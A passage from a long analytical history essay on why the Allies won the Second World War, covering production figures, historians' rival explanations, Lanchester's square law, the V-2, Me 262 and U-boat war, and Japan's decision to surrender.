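| 1938 | 800 | 284 | 359 | 351 | 169 | 2.4 |
| 1940 | 943 | 316 | 417 | 387 | 192 | 2.1 |
| 1941 | 1,094 | 344 | 359 | 412 | 196 | 2.0 |
| 1942 | 1,235 | 353 | 274 | 417 | 197 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 1,399 | 361 | 305 | 426 | 194 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 1,499 | 346 | 362 | 437 | 189 | 3.1 |

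Weapons output followed a different pattern. The naval figures below cover major warships, not merchant ships, and for Germany they count only submarines.

| Output | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft, 1942 | 24,900 | 17,700 | 21,700 | 11,600 | 6,300 |
| Combat aircraft, 1943 | 54,100 | 21,200 | 29,900 | 19,300 | 13,400 |
| Combat aircraft, 1944 | 74,100 | 22,700 | 33,200 | 34,100 | 21,000 |
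| Tanks and self-propelled guns, 1942 | 27,000 | 8,600 | 24,400 | 6,200 | 1,200 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, 1943 | 38,500 | 7,500 | 24,100 | 10,700 | 800 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, 1944 | 20,500 | 4,600 | 29,000 | 18,300 | 400 |
| Naval vessels, 1942 | 1,854 | 239 | 19 | 244 | 68 |
| Naval vessels, 1943 | 2,654 | 224 | 13 | 270 | 122 |
| Naval vessels, 1944 | 2,247 | 188 | 23 | 189 | 248 |

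In 1942 the Soviet economy was two-thirds the size of Germany's, yet the Soviet Union built four times as many tanks. One reason is that the Soviet government devoted 61% of national income to the war that year, up from 17% in 1940. Another is that Soviet factories, like American ones, used unskilled workers on assembly lines to make a few standard designs. German industry relied on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product, and it began switching to mass production only in 1942 and 1943.

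The Allies' proportional lead in aircraft production was largest in 1942. The three Allies built 3.6 times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan that year, but only 2.4 times as many in 1944, when they were winning almost everywhere. Military success came later than the largest production lead partly because it takes time to turn output into an army. The United States armed forces grew from 4 million people in 1942 to 11.4 million in 1944, and much of the country's output could not affect the fighting until these people had been trained and shipped across an ocean.

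### Material weight, German limits and Allied learning

Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, wrote in his prison cell that Germany had lost because of the Red Army's unexpected resistance, the vast supply of American armaments and Allied air power. Overy's *World War Two* begins with this list, and historians have built rival explanations on each of these causes.

John Ellis argued in *Brute Force* (1990) that the Allies won because they had far more equipment, though their commanders often used it clumsily. On this view, better generalship would have saved lives and time, but the result was hardly in doubt once the United States and the Soviet Union were both in the war.

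Adam Tooze reached a similar conclusion in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) by studying the German economy, which he described as too small and too short of raw materials to win a long war against such opponents. He also thinks that bombing hurt German production earlier than most historians had believed. A Hoover Institution essay cites his finding that British raids on the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area, sharply slowed the growth of war production in 1943.

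Richard Overy objected to explanations that make Allied victory look inevitable. According to War Room, he wrote in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that no rational person in early 1942 would have guessed how the war would end, and that many battles were very close. He concluded that the Allies "turned their economic strength into effective fighting power" and their peoples' moral energies into a will to win (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1996). According to Times Higher Education's *To Russia, with thanks*, he holds that the Allies learned faster than the Axis and were far more formidable in 1944 than in 1942.

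Overy's explanation is more persuasive than one based on material weight alone because it can account for the Allied defeats up to 1942 as well as the later victories. But it still depends heavily on resources. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victory Under Scrutiny* objects that material determinism creeps back into his account when he describes the enormous supplies behind American combat troops. Overy has shown that the Allies had to learn, which is compatible with Ellis's view that only a very rich coalition could have learned so slowly and still won.

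### O'Brien's three stages of loss

Phillips O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* (2015) argues that the war had no decisive battles. O'Brien counts equipment, whereas historians who say the Red Army beat Germany usually count soldiers, and most German soldiers did fight and die in the east. In 1943 and 1944, aircraft and naval weapons made up 83% of Japan's munitions output, 74% of America's and 65% of both Germany's and Britain's. Only the Soviet Union, at 33%, devoted most of its output to the land war.

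In a column for VoxEU, O'Brien divides the destruction of Axis equipment into three stages.

*Pre-production losses* are weapons that a country never builds because its enemy has cut off the materials or the transport. O'Brien calculates that bombing kept German aircraft output 10% below expectations in the second half of 1943. In 1944 Japan could not ship home enough bauxite and steel from its empire. The United States also had pre-production losses. According to the anonymous *Your Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), German submarines sank ships carrying materials, which prevented the building of at least twice as many American aircraft in 1942 and 1943 as the German air force destroyed in combat.

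*Production losses* happen at the factory. Before the war, air power enthusiasts hoped to cripple whole industries by bombing a few plants, but bombers were not accurate enough to do this until 1944. The raids did more damage indirectly, by driving Germany to move aircraft factories underground, far from their suppliers and the railways that had served them. Managers there had to design for compactness instead of quality, and more of the aircraft broke down.

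*Deployment losses* happen between the factory and the front. Fuel shortages made Germany and Japan cut pilot training, so pilots got lost, crashed or landed at the wrong airfield. Between November 1942 and June 1944 the Japanese navy lost 5,889 aircraft outside combat and 2,754 in combat. In 1944 Germany lost 15,327 aircraft at the front and about 15,000 elsewhere, nearly as many in total as it built that year. O'Brien says in the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015) that by 1944 the Axis was losing a quarter of its new aircraft on their first flights to the front.

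Moderate losses at each stage add up. Suppose a country plans to build 100 aircraft, but shortages prevent it from building 10% of them, bombs destroy 10% of the rest in the factory, and a quarter of the remainder never reach the front. Only about 61 arrive, although no stage removes more than a quarter.

The air war also diverted weapons from the German army. Germany had to defend its own cities, so by late 1944 only 15% of its aircraft were on the Eastern Front. Anti-aircraft guns and their ammunition made up more than a tenth of German munitions output in the last year of the war. The Red Army therefore faced a German army with little air cover, and British and American bomber crews deserve some of the credit for the later Soviet victories.

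### How much the percentages prove

O'Brien's best-known figure is that the armoured vehicles Germany lost in July 1943 at Kursk, often called the greatest tank battle in history, amounted to about 0.2% of its annual armaments output. Tanks were usually less than a tenth of that output. According to Astral Codex Ten's reviewer, Germany built more than 12,000 armoured vehicles that year. It lost about 350 (3%) in the ten most intense days of the battle and 1,331 (11%) on the whole Eastern Front in the surrounding two months. Germany could still replace them, so O'Brien is right about the principle, but the 0.2% figure makes the losses sound much smaller than they were.

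His claim that the Allies destroyed over half of Axis equipment before it reached a battlefield is harder to check. It includes weapons that Germany and Japan never built, so it depends on an estimate of what they would have built, and wartime production plans are often too optimistic. Losses outside combat also need to be compared with those of a country that was bombed less. Soviet industry was not bombed on the scale of Germany's, yet half of all Soviet combat aircraft built during the war were lost in accidents, as Harrison (2015) points out in *World War II*. Some of the German and Japanese losses must have had the same ordinary causes, such as hasty training and manufacture.

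Harrison once argued that the Eastern Front decided the war. He now accepts much of O'Brien's case but objects that equipment is not all that matters. By his figures, Germany lost 2,000 tanks, 10,000 guns and 800,000 men at Stalingrad. At 1942 production rates, German factories could replace the tanks in about four months and the guns in three, but they could not replace the men, who made up nearly a tenth of Germany's armed forces.

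Territory also mattered in the air war. American bombers could reach Japan only after marines and soldiers had taken the Mariana Islands, as Alexander notes. Sabin argues in *Why the Allies Won the Air War, 1939-1945* that without Britain, the Americans would have had no base for an air or amphibious offensive against Germany. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, Germany could have turned its resources against Britain and the United States.

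O'Brien makes an exception for Midway in June 1942, where Japan lost four aircraft carriers that it could not replace for years. Fitzgerald-Black notes this exception in *#BookReview* and adds that O'Brien neglects how battles affected the initiative and people's sense of who was winning. Midway suggests that a battle can matter a great deal when the loser needs longer to replace its losses than the enemy needs to exploit the gap, which is a better rule than "no decisive battles."

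Harrison proposes that the war was "decided everywhere at once". A sensible government shifts steel and workers from tanks to aircraft until the last unit of each adds equally to its fighting power, and at that point neither is more important. However, equal value at the margin does not imply equal total value. One more aircraft and one more tank might have been equally useful even if losing the whole air force would have been far worse than losing all the tanks, or the reverse. Governments also did not always choose sensibly, and O'Brien's book describes many Allied errors.

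### Lanchester's square law

How much is a numerical advantage worth? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave a precise answer during the First World War. Let *R* and *G* be the sizes of a red and a green force, and let *r* and *g* be the number of enemies that one red or one green soldier can eliminate in a unit of time. If everyone can see and shoot at the enemy, losses follow two equations:

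dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that *rR² − gG²* stays constant throughout the battle. Red therefore wins if *rR²* is greater than *gG²* at the start. The size of each force is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of its strength to each enemy shot.

If 100 green soldiers face 200 red ones, the green force needs weapons four times as effective to break even, since 4 × 100² = 1 × 200². If its weapons are only three times as effective, it loses every soldier and 100 red soldiers survive. Even in this simple model, tactics can reverse that result. If the green force catches the red soldiers in two separate groups of 100, one after the other, it wins with about 58 survivors.

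Historical data give little support to Lanchester's square law, under which doubling production would be worth as much as making every weapon four times better. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine studies, none of which could establish the law. One examined 60 short engagements, most two or three days long, because earlier work suggested the equations might suit brief, continuous fighting better than long battles. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes found that neither the square law nor its main rivals fitted either battle particularly well.

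The usual counterexample is the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, cite a re-analysis in which the square law had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But two versions of the equations that give less weight to troop numbers had R² values of 0.90 and 0.94 for the same battle, so the good fit is weak evidence for the square law.

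The law probably fails because soldiers hide. When soldiers cannot see the enemy and have to fire into a wood or a field, MacKay's version of the equations makes fighting strength proportional to numbers rather than to their square, so a force outnumbered two to one needs weapons only twice as effective. An analysis of many battles that MacKay cites suggests an even lower power, about 0.7, so the weapons would need to be only about 1.6 times as effective. But the best-fitting power varies enormously from battle to battle, so a government cannot use any of these figures to work out how many mediocre tanks are worth one good one.

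### France in 1940

Britain and France together had a GDP of $486 billion in 1939, against $411 billion for Germany and Austria. They also had about 5.5 million people under arms, against Germany's 4.5 million. But Germany had started preparing earlier. It devoted 23% of its national income to the military in 1939, compared with Britain's 15%, and outspent Britain by about two to one. French spending narrowed that gap.

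Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Its armoured divisions crossed the Meuse near Sedan and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. When Winston Churchill visited the French headquarters and asked where the strategic reserve was, he was told there was none. On Biddle's theory, a defence without reserves is vulnerable to this kind of breakthrough. France signed an armistice on 22 June, long before the British and French empires could mobilise their resources.

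The campaign is strong evidence that force employment can overcome a moderate material advantage in a short war. It also shows that a battle can change production. In 1941 the French economy was worth $130 billion, nearly a third as much as Germany's, and Germany extracted between 30% and 40% of the output of France, the Netherlands and Norway. France provided as much food as all the occupied Soviet territories, and more industrial materials. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer treats France as a rare exception to O'Brien's argument, but it is an important one because French factories and farms supplied Germany for the next four years.

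### The Soviet recovery

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Red Army had about 15,000 tanks and the Germans had 3,648, according to a summary of Overy's book, *Richard Overy, Why the Allies Won* (2008). The newest Soviet tanks were also better than any German tank, although most of the 15,000 were older types. These advantages did not make up for bad deployment and leadership, and the Red Army lost enormous numbers of men and vehicles and retreated to the outskirts of Moscow.

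The recovery came while the economy was at its weakest. Soviet GDP fell by a third between 1940 and 1942. In lecture notes also titled *World War II*, Harrison (2019) writes that the economy nearly collapsed because the government had mobilised too much of it. Poor countries under massive attack usually collapse, as Russia had in the First World War and China did after 1937. Harrison attributes Soviet survival to coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and rationing, a system that kept farmers from withholding food, and help from the Allies. Despite the near-collapse, the Red Army surrounded a German army at Stalingrad in November 1942 and mostly advanced from then on.

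Several theories do not fit the timing of events well. Harrison wrote in his essay that the Soviet economy regained a narrow lead over Germany's in 1943, but his corrected figures put it behind until 1945, so the larger economy did not win on the Eastern Front. O'Brien's account explains the later campaigns better than it explains Stalingrad, because he dates the heaviest pressure on German production from mid-1943. He could reply that aircraft already took about half of German munitions output before then, and that much of this effort was aimed at Britain.

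The Soviet Union both made more weapons and used them better in 1942, so the two effects are hard to separate. Soviet factories built 24,400 tanks that year, enough to replace most of the losses of 1941, and Soviet troops outnumbered German ones on the Eastern Front by about three to two. But the Red Army had been routed the year before despite a larger advantage in tanks, so output alone cannot explain why it did better in 1942. Better use of weapons would not have been enough either, because the army would have run out of them without new production. Harrison thinks German and Japanese forces were good enough to have won at any point in the war if numbers had been equal. If he is right, production was necessary for Allied victory throughout the war, though it became sufficient only after the Allies had survived long enough to learn how to use what they made.

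### O'Brien's *War and Power*

In *War and Power* (2025), O'Brien extends his argument to wars in general. He argues that a state's power rests on its ability to make the most advanced equipment in very large numbers and to improve it during the war. His example is the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which was obsolete within eight years but started a race in which only the United States and Germany had the industry to compete. Power also depends, in his view, on leadership, a society's commitment to the war, and allies. He regards armies as imperfect products of these deeper strengths.

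The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*, a mostly admiring review, notes a contradiction. O'Brien promises in his subtitle to explain who wins wars, but he writes that wars rarely end as people imagined. Because his account includes so many factors and no rule for weighing them, it risks the same circularity as Biddle's. O'Brien can point to one correct prediction. Before February 2022, he disagreed with the many analysts who expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly, because he thought they were counting weapons and overlooking how well each country could use and replace them.

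## What the V-2, the jet fighter and radar contributed to the Second World War

Between the spring and autumn of 1944, Germany became the first country to use a rocket fighter, a jet fighter, a cruise missile and a ballistic missile in combat, but it surrendered the following May. In 1943 the Allies had won the Battle of the Atlantic with less spectacular inventions, such as a new kind of radar fitted to ordinary ships and aircraft.

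### The V-2 rocket

The V-2 was a ballistic missile that could carry about a ton of explosive more than 300 kilometres. It arrived faster than sound, so nobody heard it coming. A team under the engineer Wernher von Braun first flew it successfully in October 1942, but making it a usable weapon took almost two more years. During training launches in Poland in the winter of 1943–44, rockets tended to break up as they fell back through the atmosphere, according to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* (1993).

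Launching the rockets also took a large organisation. *The Long-Range Rocket (1944-1945)*, a chapter of a British history of the country's wartime defence, describes a force of about 6,000 soldiers and nearly 1,600 vehicles that needed regular deliveries of liquid oxygen and alcohol. The soldiers had planned to fire from northern France, but the Allied armies reached it first. When the attack on London began on 8 September 1944, the rockets came from around The Hague.

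Germany built 6,550 V-2s and launched 3,170, according to Evans and Delaney (2018) in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*. According to *The Long-Range Rocket Offensive*, it aimed 1,359 of them at London, and 517 of those (38%) came down in the London civil defence region. Most of the rockets aimed at London therefore missed a region with the area of a circle 49 kilometres across.

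Evans and Delaney give the V-2's warhead as 735 kilograms, so the roughly 3,170 launched in the war carried about 2,330 tonnes between them. Even at a full tonne each, they would have carried only 3,170 tonnes. The entire V-2 campaign therefore delivered about as much as the nearly 3,000 tons of bombs that British bombers aimed at nine rocket storage depots in France in two days, 31 August and 1 September 1944.

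V-2 attacks killed about 5,000 people, fewer than two for each rocket launched. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld estimates that at least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died because of the V-2 programme. Many of them had worked in the underground factory that assembled the rockets.

The V-2 programme cost about two billion marks. Neufeld (2020) points out in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* that each V-2 cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, the slower cruise missile that Germany also fired at London. British guns and fighters destroyed 3,986 V-1s, but Germany could afford to launch 22,480, and 2,420 hit the London region. The V-1 also diverted more Allied effort than the V-2. In the summer of 1944 Allied bombers dropped about 81,000 tons of bombs on targets connected with the two weapons, mainly to stop the V-1.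 The Allies put much less effort into countering the V-2 because there was little they could do. British anti-aircraft commanders wanted to fire 150 shells into the path of each rocket, but estimates of the chance of a hit ranged from one in fifty to one in a thousand.

Evans and Delaney argue that accuracy hardly matters against a target as big as a city, and that the V-1 achieved its aims of terror and damage. The V-2 arguably did too, but terror did not bring Germany closer to winning. By January 1945, four months into the rocket attacks, London's population was only about 5% smaller than in early June 1944 and was growing by 10,000 a week. If people were moving back to the city, the British government had little reason to negotiate.

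Neufeld thinks Germany should have invested in conventional aircraft instead of the V-2. That may be right, but the V-2 needed no pilot and burned alcohol, while extra aircraft would have needed pilots and petrol, which Germany was running out of in 1944.

### The Me 262 jet fighter

The Messerschmitt Me 262 first flew on jet power in July 1942 and reached its first units in the spring of 1944. It was well over 100 kilometres an hour faster than the best Allied piston-engined fighters. Germany built about 1,430, but only about 300 saw combat.

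On 18 March 1945, in one of the largest jet attacks of the war, 37 Me 262s met 1,221 American bombers and 632 escorting fighters. The Germans shot down twelve bombers and one fighter and lost three jets. This was an excellent ratio of kills to losses, but the Americans lost only 1% of their bombers. At the same number of kills per jet, destroying 10% would have taken about 375 jets in the air at once, more than Germany used in combat during the entire war.

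The engines were one reason so few jets were flying. Early versions used nickel and other scarce metals, so the manufacturer, Junkers, redesigned them to use mostly ordinary steel, which withstood heat poorly. Mechanics had to overhaul the engines every few flying hours to prevent catastrophic failure.

Germany was also short of pilots. An engine could flame out or catch fire if the pilot opened the throttle too quickly, so the jet needed experienced pilots, and most of Germany's were dead by then. The jet burned a cheap diesel-like fuel, but the shortage of aviation petrol had cut the training of new pilots.

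The jets were most vulnerable at their airfields. They needed long, hard runways, and Germany had few of these, so Allied pilots knew where to wait. A jet that had slowed to land could not accelerate quickly enough to escape. German piston-engined fighters had to guard the airfields while the jets took off and landed. The Me 262 was supposed to win back control of the air over Germany, but it needed some control of the air to operate safely.

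### How the Allies beat the U-boats

German submarines, or U-boats, attacked convoys of merchant ships carrying supplies across the Atlantic to Britain. They waited about 20 miles apart in long lines across the likely routes. When one sighted a convoy, it followed and reported by radio, and the others gathered for a mass attack, usually on the surface at night. Submarines of the time were slow under water, so they had to surface to keep up with a convoy.

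The Allies could interfere with each step. Codebreakers read German radio messages, and the Admiralty could route convoys around the waiting line. If a U-boat found the convoy anyway, direction-finding equipment on the escorts could locate it from its radio reports. Aircraft could force it to dive and fall behind. Centimetric radar, with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, could detect a surfaced submarine in darkness or fog. Trained escort crews then had to find and sink it with depth charges or other weapons.

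The balance changed very quickly in the spring of 1943. The figures below cover all oceans, and historians' counts of lost U-boats differ slightly.

| Month, 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats | Tonnage sunk | U-boats lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 37 | 203,000 | 6 |
| February | 63 | 359,000 | 19 |
| March | 108 | 627,000 | 16 |
| April | 56 | 328,000 | 15 |
| May | 50 | 265,000 | 40 |

In March the U-boats sank almost seven ships for each submarine they lost, and in May barely more than one. On 24 May the German command ordered them out of the North Atlantic.

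Codebreaking helped Allied convoys most in January and February 1943. *Winter/Spring U-boat Offensive and the U-boat's Defeat, 1943*, a history of Allied signals intelligence, found that U-boats formed lines to catch 16 expected convoys in those months but made contact with only four, along with six others they had not expected. In March the codebreakers suffered delays while German intelligence did well, and U-boats sank more ships in convoy than in any other month of the war. But more than twice as many ships sailed in convoy in March as in February, so the losses were smaller in proportion than the total suggests.

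### The case for numbers

Historians have credited victory in the Battle of the Atlantic to different technologies. Valour Canada's *Battle of the Atlantic* treats shipborne centimetric radar as the key to Canadian successes from December 1942. Osprey Publishing's *Admiral Dönitz's Very Bad Month* credits four technologies used in the air campaign, including airborne centimetric radar, anti-submarine rockets and a torpedo that homed in on sound.

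Fisher makes the best case for a single factor in *Numbers are Essential* (2000), by looking for what changed between the defeats of March and the victory of May. Shipborne radar and direction-finding don't explain the change, because the British escorts of two convoys attacked in mid-March, SC 122 and HX 229, already had both. Those convoys still lost 22 ships, and the escorts sank no U-boats. Codebreaking and training hadn't improved much in those two months either.

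The change was in the number of ships and aircraft. In late March the Allies suspended their Arctic convoys to the Soviet Union and reduced the escorts for North Africa. The number of close escorts in the North Atlantic grew from about 75 to 95. Six new support groups, three of them with small aircraft carriers, could hurry to any convoy in trouble. The number of very-long-range aircraft, the only land-based ones that could patrol the gap in air cover south of Greenland, rose from 18 in mid-March to 35 in mid-May. Fisher puts the total increase in fighting strength at 70–90%. In May, convoy SC 130 crossed with 13 warships and strong air cover and lost no ships.

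Fisher also explains why a moderate increase in escorts could have such a large effect. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who led the Admiralty's operational research, found that a U-boat's chance of getting through depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. If a convoy doubles from 30 ships to 60 with the same shape and spacing, its perimeter grows by only about 41%, because perimeter increases with the square root of area. Doubling the escorts from 6 to 12 would therefore put about 41% more of them on each mile. A large escort could also regroup after two or three sinkings, while a small one became disorganised, which let more timid U-boat commanders attack too.

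This is strong evidence that the number of escorts explains the timing of the victory, but it does not show that escort numbers mattered more than radar or codebreaking. If the Allies had already had plenty of escorts in March and had fitted radar to them in April, the same comparison would have been evidence that radar explained the timing.

The battle around convoy ONS 5 in early May shows how the factors combined. U-boats sank twelve of its ships on 4 and 5 May, when only eight escorts were present. Then fog came down and the sea grew calmer, so the German lookouts could see very little while Allied radar worked well. More warships were also arriving, and the escorts sank five U-boats the next day. Without radar, the extra ships could not have seen the U-boats in the fog, but radar alone had not saved the convoys in March.

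Fisher's argument also covers only part of the German losses. By his count, the escorts of transatlantic convoys sank 20 of the 40 U-boats lost in May. New equipment on aircraft may explain many of the other losses, which occurred elsewhere. As he acknowledges, ten of the additional long-range aircraft carried centimetric radar, so the reinforcement raised both the number and the quality of the aircraft.

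### A test for new weapons

These cases suggest a way to judge a new weapon. An analyst can list the complementary inputs, meaning the other things the weapon needs to work, and check whether its owner has them all in the same place at the same time. The analyst must also estimate how much time the enemy will have to respond.

| Weapon | What else it needed | What was missing | The enemy's response |
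|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | Fuel, launch sites within range, and either accurate guidance or a nuclear warhead | Guidance and a nuclear warhead | No way to intercept it, but Allied armies overran or threatened launch areas |
| Me 262 | Durable engines, skilled pilots, fuel, safe airfields | Enough of any except the jet's own fuel | Patrols over its airfields within months |
| Centimetric radar in the Atlantic | Trained crews, and enough escorts and aircraft to act on a sighting | Enough escorts and aircraft, until April 1943 | Fast new submarines, but few before the winter of 1944–45 |

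The V-2 shows that a weapon can fail even when the enemy has no effective countermeasure. Germany's slow response to the Allies mattered far more in the Atlantic. Germany kept building types of submarine that had already failed, and never realised that the Allies were reading its messages. U-boats sank about 82,000 tons of shipping for each submarine lost to Allied attack at sea from the start of the war to the end of 1942, but about 6,300 tons from then until the war ended.

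To avoid circular reasoning, the analyst has to list the inputs before knowing the result. This was possible for the V-2. Neufeld argues that it should have been clear from the outset that a small number of rockets with ordinary explosives could not justify the effort. The calculation requires only the size of the warhead and a plausible number of launches. Predicting how long a jet engine made of substitute metals would last would have been much harder.

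### Would these weapons have worked if they had come earlier?

Neufeld argues that Germany's new weapons came too early, before the technologies they depended on were ready. This contradicts former German generals, who after the war blamed Hitler for delaying the weapons until it was too late.

His evidence is strong for the V-2. In 1939 the German army demanded a usable rocket by September 1941, but the first successful flight came more than a year after that deadline. Hitler's doubts slowed construction of a factory, but a factory finished sooner would have produced a defective rocket. Neufeld estimates that the struggle for priority delayed the programme by at most a few months, and perhaps a few more because too many other weapons also had top priority.

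If Germany had started firing V-2s six months earlier and kept up the rate it later achieved, about 480 a month, it would have launched about 2,900 more rockets and delivered another 2,100 tonnes of explosive. Allied leaders had worried that such attacks would disrupt preparations for the Normandy landings, but the V-2 was too inaccurate to hit particular docks or camps except by luck. In March 1945 German crews fired eleven at a captured bridge over the Rhine at Remagen, and all missed.

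The objection is stronger for the Me 262. In the autumn of 1943 German fighters inflicted such heavy losses that the Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany. Germany still had more fuel and more experienced pilots than it would a year later. A few hundred reliable jets at the start of 1944 could have greatly increased Allied losses. But large-scale production of the engine did not begin until about the middle of that year. Hitler's order to use the aircraft as a bomber, which the generals complained about, therefore probably caused little delay. Britain also had its own jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, in service by July 1944.

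The Allies might have won earlier in the Atlantic. The Royal Navy already had four small aircraft carriers in October 1942, but it used them to support the landings in North Africa and a convoy to the Soviet Union. On those duties, they helped sink no U-boats between September 1942 and April 1943. Many long-range aircraft were bombing Germany instead of protecting convoys. Fisher concludes that the Allies could have won in the autumn of 1942 if they had committed these forces to the North Atlantic. Codebreakers did not break the U-boats' current Enigma cipher until that December, so if he is right, the Allies could have won without them.

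## Why Japan surrendered in August 1945

Japan's government accepted the Allies' terms on 14 August 1945, eight days after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima and five days after a second one hit Nagasaki. Japan still had about two million soldiers in the home islands, and the Allies had not landed on any of the four main islands. Although no other event looks so much like the victory of a single weapon, the bombs were not the only pressure on Japan. The Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week, and American forces had already sunk most of its merchant ships and burned large parts of its cities.

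### What the bomb depended on

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, cost $2 billion. It employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The first test came on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

The bomb also needed an aircraft that could carry it and a base within range of Japan. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) gives the Hiroshima bomb's weight as about 9,000 pounds (4.1 tonnes). According to *The Winning Weapon?* (Wilson, 2007), a B-29 bomber flying to Japan from the Mariana Islands could carry only 8,000 to 10,000 pounds. One atomic bomb therefore took up nearly its whole load. The United States had captured those islands from Japan in 1944, which required a fleet able to beat the Japanese navy and land tens of thousands of troops.

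After bombing Nagasaki, the United States could have dropped a third atomic bomb some time after 19 August and a fourth in early September, according to Hasegawa (2007) in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*. It planned to have ten bombs by the end of November. These were far too few to destroy an army of two million, so the bomb could end the war in 1945 only if Japan's leaders chose to stop fighting.

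### Japan's position in July 1945

According to Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), the American naval blockade had sunk about three-quarters of Japan's merchant shipping by late 1944. By the following summer, only remnants of the Japanese navy survived, and the blockade had cut off all outside supplies, including oil, iron ore, rubber and food. Frank, in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, describes forecasts in Japanese staff papers from June 1945 that shortages would endanger much of the population within the next year. A vice army minister admitted to parliament that, because of food shortages, Japan could fight for at most one more year.

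In March 1945 American bombers switched from aiming at particular factories to burning whole districts. A raid on Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March burned 16 square miles (41 square kilometres) and killed between 90,000 and 100,000 people, according to the US Army Heritage and Education Center. Over the spring and summer the bombers attacked 66 cities besides Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Planners were running out of targets, and the bombers had begun to attack towns of 30,000 people.

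Wilson argues that Japan's leaders may have seen little difference between conventional raids on their cities and Hiroshima. A raid by 500 B-29s, each carrying 8,000 to 10,000 pounds of bombs, delivered 2 to 2.5 kilotons, so the 16-kiloton Hiroshima bomb was six to eight times as powerful. Wilson puts the raid at 4 to 5 kilotons and the ratio at three or four. His conclusion largely holds despite this error, because a single explosion wastes much of its force at the centre. The area a blast flattens grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its energy, so 16,000 tons of explosive in one place flatten about as much ground as 635 one-ton bombs spread evenly. By Wilson's count, eight of the 25 cities attacked in the three weeks before Hiroshima suffered more damage than Hiroshima did, though none had as many casualties. The atomic bomb was new in that it let one aircraft cause damage that had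 previously required hundreds.

A Supreme War Council of six men in effect governed Japan under Emperor Hirohito. Its members were Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai, Army Minister Korechika Anami, and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda. All six knew Japan was losing, but they disagreed about how to get better terms than the unconditional surrender the Allies demanded.

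The military members put their hopes in a plan called Ketsu Go. They correctly guessed that the Americans would land on Kyushu, the southernmost main island, and wanted to kill so many of them that the United States would offer a compromise. By August they had 14 divisions on the island, and Japan had about 10,700 aircraft, many of them meant for suicide attacks. American planners had expected eight to ten divisions and no more than 3,000 aircraft. Frank reports that when radio intercepts revealed the build-up, General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might soon have no numerical advantage.

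Togo and his allies preferred diplomacy and hoped that the Soviet Union, whose neutrality pact with Japan ran until April 1946, would mediate. On 10 July the government decided to send a former prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, to Moscow. Japan's ambassador there, Naotake Sato, thought the mission hopeless, partly because his government could not agree on any terms for him to offer. Neither Sato nor his government knew that Stalin had already promised his allies that he would attack Japan.

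On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened destruction if Japan refused. It did not promise that the emperor could keep his throne. Stalin had not signed it, and Japanese officials took this as a sign that Soviet mediation was still possible.

### How a weapon makes a government give in

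Brute force can destroy an enemy without his agreement, but coercion requires someone on the other side to decide to stop while he could still fight. Sullivan draws this distinction in *Mechanism for Strategic Coercion*, and Hasegawa made the same one when he told Stars and Stripes that "true defeat and surrender are two different things."

A simple model shows the choice that leaders face:

value of fighting on = (chance of better terms × value of better terms) − expected harm

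Leaders fight on while they expect it to be better than surrendering now. Suppose they value better terms at 100 points, give themselves a 30% chance of getting them, and expect 20 points of harm from fighting on. Fighting on is then worth 30 − 20 = 10 points more than surrendering. An attacker can change their minds by raising the expected harm above 30 points, which Pape calls punishment, or by lowering their chance of better terms below 20%, which he calls denial.

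In this model, harm means damage to whatever the leaders care about, which may not include their people's suffering. Hasegawa argues that Japan's leaders, including Togo and the emperor, would have sacrificed millions more Japanese to preserve the imperial system. The burning of cities could still frighten them if it seemed likely to cause a revolution. Otherwise, an attacker had to convince them that neither Ketsu Go, the plan to defend the home islands, nor Soviet mediation would bring better terms.

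Sullivan points out that Pape's theory treats a state as a single rational actor, but Japan's leaders decided by consensus, and a minister could bring down the cabinet by resigning. Once the leaders decided to surrender, the armed forces still had to obey. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in the spring of 1945 that Japanese forces might not, in which case the United States would have to defeat four to five million armed men one group at a time, across Asia and the Pacific as well as in Japan.

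### From Hiroshima to the surrender

The bomb fell on Hiroshima on the morning of 6 August. President Harry Truman's announcement that it was atomic reached Tokyo at about 1 a.m. on 7 August. At a cabinet meeting that afternoon, the army played down the attack, and the ministers agreed to send investigators and to protest through the Red Cross. At 3:40 p.m. Togo telegraphed Sato, telling him to get an answer from the Soviet government at once.

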